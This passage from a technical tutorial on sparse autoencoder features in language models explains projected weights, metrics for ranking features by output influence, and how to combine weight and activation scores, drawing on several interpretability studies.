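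### From decoder vector to projected weights

The model computes the logit of token $t$ by normalising the final residual stream and taking its dot product with row $t$ of the output matrix. RMSNorm divides the stream by $r$, the root mean square of its entries, and you can multiply its learned scales into the output matrix beforehand. If $o_t$ is the resulting row for token $t$, feature $i$ directly adds this much to the token's logit:

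$$\frac{f_i(x)}{r}\,(o_t \cdot d_i)$$

The projected weight is the part that doesn't depend on the text:

$$w_{it} = o_t \cdot d_i$$

Leaving out $r$ doesn't affect rankings within a single text position, because $r is the same for every feature and vocabulary token at that position. But $r$ differs between positions, so a projected weight of 2 doesn't always mean two logits per unit of activation. The formula also treats $r$ as fixed, although removing a feature changes it slightly. In a model with LayerNorm, you need to subtract the mean of the decoder vector's entries first.

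Softmax ignores any amount that is added equally to all logits. A feature that raises every token by 3 has no direct effect on the probabilities, and subtracting the average row of the output matrix from all rows removes this common part. In the code below, `W` holds the normalised decoder vectors of the live features, as in the earlier procedure:

```python
O = output_matrix * norm_scales      # one row per token
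O = O - O.mean(axis=0)               # drop what all tokens share
P = W @ O.T                          # features by tokens
top_tokens = np.argsort(-P, axis=1)[:, :10]
largest = P.max(axis=1)
spread = P.std(axis=1)
kurtosis = (P**4).mean(axis=1) / spread**4 - 3
```

Rotating the residual stream by a matrix $Q$ turns $d_i$ into $Qd_i$ and $o_t$ into $Qo_t$. Rotations preserve dot products, so $Qo_t \cdot Qd_i = o_t \cdot d_i$ and the projected weights stay the same.

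The two decoder vectors from the rotation example, $u = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, show how much this can matter. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens:

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Projected weight of $u$ | Projected weight of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0.4, 1.2, 1.0, 1.4) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| London | (0.2, −0.4, 0.6, −0.4) | 0.2 | 0 |
| the | (−0.3, −0.5, −0.8, −0.4) | −0.3 | −1.0 |
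| blue | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.8, −0.6) | −0.3 | −1.0 |

The top decoder weight of $u$ is twice that of $v$, but the largest projected weight of $v$ is five times that of $u$. If $r = 1$, one unit of activation along $v$ multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "the" by $e^3$, or about 20, while one unit along $u$ multiplies them by about 2.

### Summarising the projected weights in one number

To rank features, one has to reduce each feature's list of projected weights to a single number. Three common choices are the largest value, the spread (the standard deviation over the vocabulary) and the kurtosis. They can give very different rankings, as four made-up features in a model with 10,000 tokens illustrate:

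| Projected weights | Largest value | Spread | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token raised by 5, the rest at 0 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 9,995 |
| 100 tokens raised by 2, the rest at 0 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 95 |
| Half the tokens raised by 0.5, half lowered by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Normally distributed noise | about 0.77 | 0.20 | about 0 |

The largest value is high for features that strongly promote at least one token. It is the closest equivalent to the largest decoder weight, except that each entry corresponds to a token rather than an arbitrary axis. It can also be high by chance, as in the table, where the noise feature has a higher largest value than the feature that splits the vocabulary in half. If suppressing a token should count as much as promoting one, the largest absolute value is a better measure.

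The spread is highest for features that change the logits of many tokens, for example by raising those of all tokens that start with a space and lowering the rest. It barely rises for the feature that promotes one token, although this feature could have the largest effect of the four on a text where that token is plausible.

Kurtosis measures only how concentrated a feature's projected weights are, as does the top weight of a unit decoder vector. It doesn't measure strength, because doubling all the projected weights leaves it unchanged. It is therefore better for sorting features into kinds than for ranking their influence. A feature with high kurtosis usually has a short list of tokens worth reading. When kurtosis is near zero, the top ten tokens may well be noise.

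You can convert any of these numbers into a percentile with the same code as before. The percentile then ranks features by a quantity that has a defined connection to the output.

### How many features point at recognisable tokens

The most extensive weight-only study of SAE features is by Liu and Deng, who first released it in early 2026 under the title *Beyond Activation Patterns* and later revised and retitled it. They analysed 100 SAEs, one for the residual stream after each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma dictionaries have about 16,000 features each and the Llama dictionaries about 32,000. For every feature, they computed three kinds of projection:

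- the encoder weights multiplied by the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, to find tokens that might activate the feature;
- the decoder vector multiplied by the output matrix, to find tokens that the feature promotes;
- the decoder vector multiplied by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads.

To decide automatically whether a feature's largest projected weights belong to a coherent set of tokens, they compared 23 candidate metrics and kept three. The first is how similarly the top ten tokens are spelled, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into another. The second is the cosine similarity of those tokens' embeddings. The third is the entropy of the top 100 projected weights after a softmax, which is low if a few tokens dominate. They set each cut-off at the metric's median in one layer, about two thirds of the way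 through the model, and applied it to all layers. They called a feature "semantic" if it passed all three tests.

In the paper's first version, about a quarter of features passed. In the revised version, the figures are 24.0% for Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% for Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% for Llama-3.1-8B (down from 23.3%).

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, so the claim that a quarter of features predict output tokens applies to one reasonable definition. In the layer used for calibration, the cut-offs are set so that half of the features pass each test. At most half can therefore pass all three, and about an eighth would if the tests were unrelated. With looser cut-offs at the 25th percentile, about 50% of Gemma features and 33% of Llama features pass. With stricter cut-offs at the 75th percentile, 10% and 7% pass.

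To check the definition, Liu and Deng showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of many features and asked whether the tokens shared one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the results of the three tests about 90% of the time or more. But the sample contained only features that had passed or failed all three tests, so agreement would probably be lower for features that passed some and failed others.

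The pattern across layers is more robust, since it keeps nearly the same shape at all these cut-offs. In the Gemma models, the share of semantic features is high in early layers (44% in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B), drops in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, the share starts near zero and rises to over 60% in the last layer.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embedding matrix. Gemma uses one matrix both to read input tokens and to compute output logits, while Llama uses two. In an early layer of Gemma, a feature that represents the current word "dog" will also project onto "dog" in the output, whether or not it helps predict "dog" as the next word. Llama's early features also align with tokens, but through the encoder and the embedding matrix, and this alignment nearly vanishes after the first third of the model. An interpretable list of promoted tokens in an early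 Gemma layer is therefore weaker evidence that the feature affects the next token than the same list would be in a late layer.

### What the ablations add

The ablation experiment described earlier found a large gap between token-aligned and matched features, but its readout favored the aligned ones. The revised paper also measures the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which doesn't depend on choosing a token in advance, and the gap remains. The median KL divergence was between 0.016 and 0.38 for aligned features, depending on the layer, and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for matched ones.

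The matching is weaker than it sounds. Liu and Deng required the two decoder norms to be within 5% of each other, but both SAE collections come with unit-length decoder vectors, so this condition excludes almost nothing. The text for each pair was the aligned feature's top-activating prompt, cut off at the token where that feature fired most strongly, while the matched feature only had to fire at that token. The aligned features may therefore have contributed more to the residual stream, as well as pointing in a more effective direction.

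Activation is unlikely to explain the whole gap in logits. If it did, it would have to be about 11 times higher for the aligned features in the layer with the smallest gap, and over 200 times higher in the layer with the largest. Matching the pairs on activation would show how much of the gap is due to direction.

Normalising each decoder vector separately doesn't match what the model does, which is to normalise the whole residual stream at once. Liu and Deng compared attention scores with and without the separate normalisation in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation in each layer they sampled was between 0.88 and 0.99, so the step preserves most of the order. They didn't run this check for the output matrix or compare the scores with those produced by the model's normalisation on real text.

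If an SAE's decoder vectors all have unit length, applying RMSNorm before projecting them onto the output matrix divides each one by the same number, $1/\sqrt{D}$ for $D$ entries, so the division can't change the order of the features. Within RMSNorm, only the learned scales can change the order, and the formula for $w_{it}$ includes them. If the decoder norms differ, normalising each vector separately discards the differences in length, so the activations have to account for them.

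### Features that act through later layers

About three quarters of the features in this study don't promote a clear set of tokens. Some of them may still affect the output through later layers, so a small projected weight doesn't imply a small effect.

Liu and Deng looked for such features in the next layer's attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token that the current token can attend to. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant, gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Liu and Deng computed the query and key that each decoder vector would produce alone, then the attention score for every pair of features in the dictionary.

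A feature counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten highest attention shares added up to more than 95%. Averaged over layers, 40% of features in Gemma-2-2B were query specialists, compared with 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A feature counted as a key hub if the ten features that attended to it most gave it over 25% of their attention on average. Key hubs were much rarer, at 3%, 6% and 1% in the same three models. Both kinds were broadly more common in the middle layers, where fewer features point at clear tokens.

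Ablation supports these labels. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a matched feature in 93–100% of pairs, and the median ratio between the two changes was at least 43 in every layer tested. For key hubs, the figure was 88–98% of pairs, although the changes were small, at around a thousandth of each later token's attention. These comparisons have the same problem with unmatched activations. They also measure only changes in the attention pattern, not in the model's next-token probabilities.

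The lower rates in Llama may partly reflect the method. In the simulated softmax, each feature competes with the entire dictionary, which is twice as large for Llama, while a real text activates only a few hundred features at a time. A larger dictionary may also split one concept into several features. If two features have perpendicular unit decoder vectors whose sum points in the concept's direction, each vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that direction. Each feature then gets 71% of the projected weight a single feature would have had, provided the token's row points along the concept. Features used mainly by attention heads two or more layers later don't show up in this analysis, and some features write mostly in directions that the output matrix barely reads.

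### What weights describe well, and where they need context

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how far weights alone can go in describing features in words. They worked with transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their first method, WeightLens, builds a description in three steps:

1. Multiply the encoder weights by the embedding matrix and the decoder vector by the output matrix, and keep the tokens whose values are outliers.
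2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

A token counts as an outlier if its projected weight is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean for GPT-2, or 4.5 for the other two models. Because vocabularies are large, some tokens can pass these cut-offs by chance. If a GPT-2 feature's projected weights were normally distributed, one or two of the 50,257 tokens would pass. A single outlier is therefore not evidence that the feature promotes that token, but five outliers that are spellings of the same word probably are.

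WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In a test on about 250 features per layer, these descriptions predicted what would activate a feature as well as or better than descriptions based on top-activating texts. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature fires only on what the description covers. A description like "the word *apologize*" can be correct but miss most of the contexts where the feature fires.

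As in Liu and Deng's study, the middle layers of Gemma and Llama were the hardest to describe. Few features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had a valid token-level description, even though only about six fire there at a time. Most of the layer's features responded to specific patterns in context. Descriptions based on activating texts also did poorly on the features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so the problem isn't limited to reading weights.

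The validation in step 3 covers only input tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had no equivalent check for the tokens that a feature promotes, so they made that part of the description optional. This matters because ranking features by their effect on the output would rely on the promoted tokens. WeightLens as a whole needs changes to work on SAEs, but the multiplication by the output matrix stays the same.

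Their second method, CircuitLens, adds context. To find what triggers a feature, it traces the activation back through the attention heads to earlier tokens. To find what the feature changes, it uses a version of the projected weight that includes the later layers:

$$f_i(x)\;\big(d_i \cdot J(x)\cdot u_t\big)$$

The matrix $J(x)$ describes how a small change at the feature's layer affects the end of the residual stream on this text, with attention patterns and other nonlinear steps held fixed. Here $u_t$ is the output matrix's entry for token $t$. If later layers and normalisation changed nothing, $J$ would be the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to activation times projected weight. The difference between the full formula and that product is the effect that the weights alone don't capture.

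One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs, which suggests very little about its role. CircuitLens found that it mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", sometimes over several generated tokens. A list of projected weights covers only the next token, so it could contain "basis" but not the phrase. Tracing the output takes a forward and a backward pass for each generated token, which is far more compute than the single matrix multiplication needed for the projection.

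### Large weights that hardly matter

A large projected weight can also overstate a feature's effect. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features and tokens, so the feature and token vectors can't all be perpendicular. Training a feature to promote one token therefore tends to give it non-zero weights on unrelated tokens. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

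They trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They multiplied the matrices to get a direct weight between every pair of connected components, about 331 million weights in total. The weights from features to output tokens are projected weights as defined above. They scored each weight in two ways.

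*Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output. It estimates the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text. For a weight $w_{it}$ from feature $i$ to token $t$, the formula is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{it}^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)^2\,p_t(1-p_t)\big]$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative one means that it makes them worse.

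The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ explains how a large weight can be ineffective. Suppose a feature always fires at strength 1. A weight of 2 onto a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 onto a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 10,000 times as much.

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case endings.

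Weights from features to tokens vary in the same way. For a feature that fires mainly on Chinese text, the largest projected weights are to a Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, and these are ineffective or harmful. The raw size of the weights does not distinguish the two features. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights stay near the top.

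Across the whole model, almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, against a total loss of 3.38. Removing the same share by raw size raised the loss far more. These figures come from a tiny model, and Turner and colleagues don't expect their methods to scale easily to large ones. But the cause, too many vectors in too few dimensions, is also present in large models.

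For ranking features by influence, effectiveness is the more relevant score, since a harmful weight still changes the output. The formula extends from single weights to a whole feature. If $w_i$ is the feature's full list of projected weights, its direct effectiveness is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(w_i)\big]$$

in a model without normalisation; otherwise, divide by $r^2$ inside the average. $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of the projected weights, with each token weighted by its probability. The spread in the earlier table instead gives every token the same weight. In the four-token example, if the model is undecided between "Paris" and "London", the variance is 1 for $v$ and 0.01 for $u$. If it is undecided between "the" and "blue", both variances are zero, because each feature moves the two tokens equally.

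Computing this score requires only forward passes, without a separate ablation for each feature. In a model with many layers, it covers only the direct path.

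## How to combine the weight rank with activation strength

A high weight percentile or a sensible list of promoted tokens describes only what a feature would write if it fired. To estimate what it writes in practice, the heuristic also measures how strongly the feature fires on a set of texts. It then sets one cut-off for weight percentile and another for activation strength, and groups features by which cut-offs they meet.

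### The sorting procedure

1. Choose a set of texts, run the model on them, and record every feature's activation at every token.
2. Reduce each feature's activations to one number, such as its highest value or its average.
3. Choose a cut-off for the weight percentile, such as 90, and another for the activation number.
4. Put each live feature in one of four cells:

| | Strong activation | Weak activation |
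|---|---|---|
| **High weight percentile** | Driver | Output-only feature |
| **Low weight percentile** | (no name) | Weak feature |

The table has no name for features with strong activation and a low weight percentile, and this group can be large. Suppose each cut-off selects the top tenth of 16,384 live features, and weight and activation are unrelated. The table then contains about 164 drivers, 1,475 output-only features, 13,270 weak features and 1,475 unnamed features. The list of drivers would omit nine out of ten strongly active features.

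This example uses four invented features whose decoder vectors have the same shape and differ only in length, so a feature with a larger norm also has a larger top weight.

| Feature | Activation | Decoder norm | Cell | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.5 | Driver | 30 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | Output-only | 0.75 |
| C | 20 | 0.2 | (no name) | 4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | Weak | 0.1 |

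Feature C writes more than five times as much as feature B, but the heuristic would flag B as potentially influential and leave C off every list. Which of the two writes more depends on how far each is from the cut-offs, but the cells record only which side of each cut-off a feature is on. If C's norm were 0.02 instead of 0.2, C would be in the same cell but write only 0.4, less than B.

### Rescaling moves features between cells

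A feature with an activation of 1 and a decoder norm of 4 writes the same vector as one with an activation of 4 and a norm of 1, if both point in the same direction. But if the cut-offs for activation and norm are both 2, the first feature is classed as output-only and the second falls in the unnamed cell for high activation and low norm. As explained earlier, some training methods don't determine which version is learned, so a feature's class can depend on the scale it happened to get in training.

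Normalising the decoder vectors removes this ambiguity, but it also removes most of the reason for having a weight axis. After normalisation, features A to D have activations of 30, 0.75, 4 and 0.1. Their decoder vectors now have the same shape and length, so their top weights tie. If these four features made up the whole dictionary, they would all have a weight percentile of 0, and only their activations would differ.

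In a real dictionary with unit-norm decoder vectors, top weights differ only because some vectors are more concentrated in a few entries than others. For example, two features with activations of 30 both write vectors of length 30, even if one has a top weight of 0.5 and the other has 0.08. Under the table's categories, one would be a driver and the other would have no label.

### Why the product is safer

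The length of a feature's contribution, $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$, avoids these problems. It is the same before and after rescaling, it needs one cut-off instead of two, and it preserves the distances between features. It also puts C ahead of B in the example.

With the variables from the earlier code, and `acts` as a table of activations with one row per token, the calculation is short:

```python
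length = acts[:, live] * norms[live]     # contribution lengths
peak = length.max(axis=0)
frequency = (length > 0).mean(axis=0)
mean_all = length.mean(axis=0)
mean_active = mean_all / np.maximum(frequency, 1e-12)
mean_square = (length**2).mean(axis=0)
```

The full table for a million tokens and 16,384 features would take about 65 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so it is better to process the texts in batches and keep running totals.

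If all decoder norms are 1, the product of activation and decoder norm equals the activation, so the norm can't help to find influential features. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) found no difference in decoder magnitude between features with large estimated effects and matched controls. However, the SAEs for this test came from Gemma Scope, which fixes all decoder norms at 1, so the test could hardly have found a difference.

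The product still leaves out the effect of direction, which the slope $s_i(x)$ accounts for in the earlier approximation of the ablation effect. A contribution of length 30 with a slope of 0.01 changes the readout by 0.3, while one of length 4 with a slope of 1 changes it by 4.

Differences of this size occur in real models. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to the activations of language models, including GPT-2, and measured the change in prediction loss. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with the size of the change, and the effect could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on the vector's direction. An estimate based on the gradient, which takes direction into account, generally predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for small added vectors. SAE decoder vectors aren't random directions,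 so their effects may vary by a different amount. But a tenfold difference in contribution length probably isn't enough to tell confidently which of two features matters more.

### Which activation number to use

The length of a feature's contribution varies from token to token, so ranking features requires summarizing it across the texts. Common ways of doing this favor different features, as three more invented examples show. Each has a unit norm and always fires at the same strength.

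| | Rare and strong | Occasional | Common and weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.01% of tokens | 1% of tokens | 50% of tokens |
| Peak | **50** | 6 | 0.4 |
| Mean when active | **50** | 6 | 0.4 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.005 | 0.06 | **0.2** |
| Mean square | 0.25 | **0.36** | 0.08 |

Each of the three features comes first by at least one measure.

**Peak** favors features with at least one extreme activation. It helps check whether a feature can fire strongly. But it depends on a single token and can only grow as you add texts, so peaks from text sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

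**Mean when active** is less sensitive to a single outlier, but it doesn't reflect how often the feature fires. A feature that fires once at strength 50 gets the same score as one that fires at that strength on every token.

**Frequency** has the opposite problem, because it ignores strength. Sorting by frequency puts features that fire on almost every input at the top, and some dictionaries contain many of these. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined over 600 SAEs and found one in which about 10% of features fired on more than 90% of inputs. In a typical SAE, the share was only a few hundredths of a percent.

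Features that fire often may even be less likely to have large effects on the output. Sarkar and Deka compared firing frequency with influence in 20 SAEs of four types, estimating each feature's effect on the output by multiplying activations by gradients. In three of the four types, features that fired less often were more likely to be among those with the largest estimated effects, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. TopK SAEs were the exception, at +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the TopK rule, which lets a feature fire only if it is among the strongest on a token, so features that fire frequently also tend to fire strongly.

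The **mean over all tokens** is the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires times its mean activation when it fires. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens at strength 10 therefore has the same mean as one that fires on 10% of tokens at strength 1.

**Mean square** gives more weight to strong activations. If a feature fires with frequency $\nu$, and its activation when active has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

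$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \nu\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

Doubling a feature's activation strength quadruples its mean square activation, while doubling how often it fires only doubles it. The mean square is therefore a compromise between measures that ignore frequency and those that ignore strength, but a few huge activations can dominate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in some models, features that reconstruct one enormous component of the model's activity fill the top of importance rankings.

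Zhang and Wang use another measure, *mean dominance*. They divide each feature's activation by the sum of all activations on the same input, then average over inputs:

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

An activation of 5 counts for 50% if the total is 10 and for 5% if the total is 100. This prevents inputs with unusually large total activation from dominating the average. If an SAE's decoder vectors don't have unit norm, the formula should multiply each activation by the norm of its feature's decoder vector.

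None of these measures separates features that vary between texts from features that are always on. A feature that fires at strength 3 on every token has a large mean and mean square, even though it acts much like a fixed offset. Removing it could change the output everywhere, but its activation can't explain why the model treats two texts differently. The standard deviation of the activation over all tokens is more informative for that question, since it is zero for such a feature.

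### What mean square has going for it

The best evidence for any of these measures comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, which tests how well part of a dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations. Peter and Søgaard trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 65,000 features on the residual stream of an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. They sorted the features by mean square or by frequency, or left them unsorted. They then kept only the first $G$ features and reduced the number of active features per token in proportion to $G$. Sorting by mean square gave the lowest reconstruction error at every size.

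There is a simple reason to expect this. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the SAE's reconstruction error on a token. Removing feature $i$ adds its contribution to the error, so the new squared error is

$$\lVert e + f_i d_i\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 + 2f_i\,(e\cdot d_i) + f_i^2\,\lVert d_i\rVert^2$$

If the error doesn't systematically point along or against $d_i$, the middle term averages to about zero. Removing the feature then increases the mean squared error by the average of $f_i^2\lVert d_i\rVert^2$, which is the feature's mean squared activation when decoder vectors have unit norm. If several features are removed at once, the overlap between their decoder vectors also affects the error, so the ranking isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

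This argument is about reconstruction error, which weights all directions in the residual stream equally, even though some directions affect the rest of the model more than others. Peter and Søgaard found a correlation of about 0.8 between reconstruction error and a measure of how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activity. That correlation is between measures of whole reconstructions, so it doesn't imply that ranking individual features by mean square would correlate at 0.8 with ranking them by ablation effect.

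A feature's mean square activation partly reflects its direct effect on the output. The earlier formula for direct effectiveness averages $f_i^2$ times the variance of the feature's projected weights under the model's token probabilities. If that variance were equal for all features and texts, ranking features by mean square would be the same as ranking them by direct effectiveness. But the variance differs between features because it depends on each feature's direction.

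Dictionary size also affects these scores. When Peter and Søgaard cut their 65,000-feature SAE down to its top 16,000 features, it did better than an SAE trained with 16,000 features, but worse than the 33,000-feature SAE cut down to the same size. They suggest that a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, each with a smaller share of the original's importance. A feature may therefore score low because it is only one part of a split feature.

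Zhang and Wang give an example of such a division in a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each vector to the residual stream at positions where neither feature was active, both raised the logit of the token "aim" by about 0.6 on average. A measure of how much the model writes in this direction should add up both features' contributions along it before ranking.

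### Where to put the cut-offs

Activation strength doesn't divide features clearly into strong and weak. Peter and Søgaard found that in the middle of the ranking, mean square roughly follows a power law with exponents from −1.03 to −1.27, so going ten times further down the ranking reduces it by a factor of 11 to 19. On a log-log plot, this part of the ranking is close to a straight line, with no gap to suggest a cut-off. The least-used features fall off faster than the power law predicts, but the resulting bend only separates the very weak from the weak.

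Another option is to keep just enough features to reach a chosen share of the total activation. Zhang and Wang measured these shares, and the figures below are medians over all their SAEs. The last column applies them to a dictionary of 16,384 features.

| Share of total activation | Share of features needed | Features out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3% | 541 |
| 75% | 11.8% | 1,933 |
| 90% | 26.6% | 4,358 |

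The top tenth of features by activation therefore account for somewhat over 70% of the total activation in a typical SAE. If activation is unrelated to the weight percentile, also requiring features to be in the top tenth by top weight reduces this to about 7%. The unnamed features, which pass only the activation cut-off, would hold over 60%, about nine times as much as the drivers, which pass both.

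The right cut-off also depends on the type of SAE. To reach 90% of the total, the median Matryoshka SAE (a type whose first features have to give a usable reconstruction alone) needs 14% of its features, while a standard ReLU SAE needs 18%, a TopK SAE 23% and a JumpReLU SAE 30%. Gated SAEs need 57%, but this probably isn't typical of well-tuned ones, because Zhang and Wang's had more active features per token than the model's activity had dimensions, probably because the researchers reused training settings from other models. In one ReLU SAE, about 2.5% of the features accounted for almost all of the activation. Cutting off at a fixed share of the total would therefore keep the same proportion of activity in each SAE, whereas the proportion kept by a fixed percentile would vary widely.

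These figures measure activation without the decoder norm, so they describe contribution lengths only in SAEs whose decoder norms are equal. Zhang and Wang also didn't ablate features to produce these figures, so they don't show that the top 27% of features have 90% of the *effect* on the output.

Whichever rule one chooses, it is worth repeating the sorting with cut-offs that halve and double the number of selected features, to check whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

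### When "output-only" just means "not triggered"

An SAE feature can affect the output only when the input activates it, so the name "output-only" is misleading. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses the term "output features" differently, defining them by their measured effect on the output. If a feature has a high weight percentile but activates weakly, the texts may just not have contained what triggers it. For example, a feature for Korean legal terms won't fire on English recipes.

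Small text sets make this very common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares pairs of inputs using 26 Gemma Scope SAEs with 425,984 features in total. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 features differ in activation within a pair, so each pair provides evidence on at most about 7% of them.

If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. Zhang and Wang point out that a feature with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 is expected to fire only 0.12 times in a sample of about 12,000 tokens. It would go unseen in about 89% of such samples. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about $3/p$ tokens, or 300,000 for this feature. In practice, firings cluster in documents on the same subject, so the sample should include many documents.

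More text of the same kind may not help. Sarkar and Deka used 56 features in Pythia-70M that Marks, Rager and colleagues had identified as part of a circuit for subject–verb agreement. On prompts designed for this task, ranking features by estimated effect put 55 of the 56 in the top 5%. The ranking used gradients as well as activations, yet on general text it put only about 4% of the 56 in the top 5%, which is what one would expect from picking features at random.

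To find out whether an output-only feature is merely untriggered, you can go through these steps:

1. Run the model on a wider corpus that includes code, several languages, dialogue and technical writing, and record the feature's peak activation in each kind of text.
2. Multiply the feature's encoder weights by the embedding matrix, as in WeightLens, and put the highest-scoring tokens into short test sentences.
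3. Compare the feature's new peak with those of other features. If it is now high, the feature was untriggered, and the wider corpus shows where it matters.
4. If the peak is still low after millions of varied tokens, the feature probably is weak in ordinary use, whatever its decoder weights are.

A feature's activation on one kind of text is still the right number for questions about that text. Measuring it on the wider corpus only changes what one can claim about the feature in general.

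Another common method is to choose texts that display a particular behavior and look for features that fire more on them than on other texts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that such scores rank features but don't predict how much editing them would change the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that a search based only on activation patterns can miss features that have the desired effect on the output.

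### The case for keeping weakly active features

Discarding the features in the bottom right cell risks losing some that matter, because a feature with small activations can still be important if the model is very sensitive to its direction. Olmo and colleagues made this argument against ordinary SAEs in 2024. Training rewards an SAE for reducing reconstruction error, so it gives little reward for representing something that adds a short vector to the model's activity, even if that vector strongly affects the output.

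Their solution, the gradient SAE, changes how a TopK SAE chooses the $K$ features that stay active. An ordinary TopK SAE ranks features by their encoder output $z_i$. A gradient SAE ranks them by

$$z_i + \beta\,z_i\,\lvert d_i\cdot\nabla_x L\rvert$$

where $L$ is the language model's prediction loss and $\nabla_x L$ its gradient with respect to the model's activity. The second term estimates how much the loss would change if one switched the feature off, and $\beta$ sets how much this estimate counts. Suppose two features have encoder outputs of 10 and 1, and the loss changes by 0.001 and 0.1 per unit of activation. Switching them off would change the loss by about 0.01 and 0.1, so with a large $\beta$ the weaker feature stays active and the stronger one may not.

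Olmo and colleagues trained gradient SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with a $\beta$ of 100,000. These SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK SAEs and added slightly less loss when the model ran on the reconstructions. With 32 active features per token, 34% of the features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK.

For each feature, they then looked up the tokens with the largest projected weights, added a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the model's activity, and measured how much those tokens' probability rose. All steering vectors had the same length, so differences in activation couldn't affect the result. The average rise was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs. The most effective features were about equally strong in both, but the gradient SAEs had fewer features with little effect on their tokens.

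This supports the claim that activation strength is a poor guide to which directions matter. It doesn't show how many weakly active features in an ordinary SAE have strong effects, because the two kinds of SAE learn different dictionaries. If Olmo and colleagues are right about training, ordinary dictionaries lack some influential directions, and no cut-off can recover them. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) also uses gradients to identify influential features.

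*Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a post about an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, tests this more directly. Its starting point is that a feature's strong activations usually make sense while its weak ones often don't. One feature, for example, fires strongly on apostrophes but weakly on many unrelated tokens. If weak activations were just noise, removing them should make the reconstruction worse without hurting the model's predictions.

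The post compares four rules for removing them:

- remove the $k$ weakest activations on each token;
- remove activations below some percentage of the feature's own maximum;
- remove the lowest activations of each feature, such as the bottom 10%;
- remove all activations below one threshold shared by all features.

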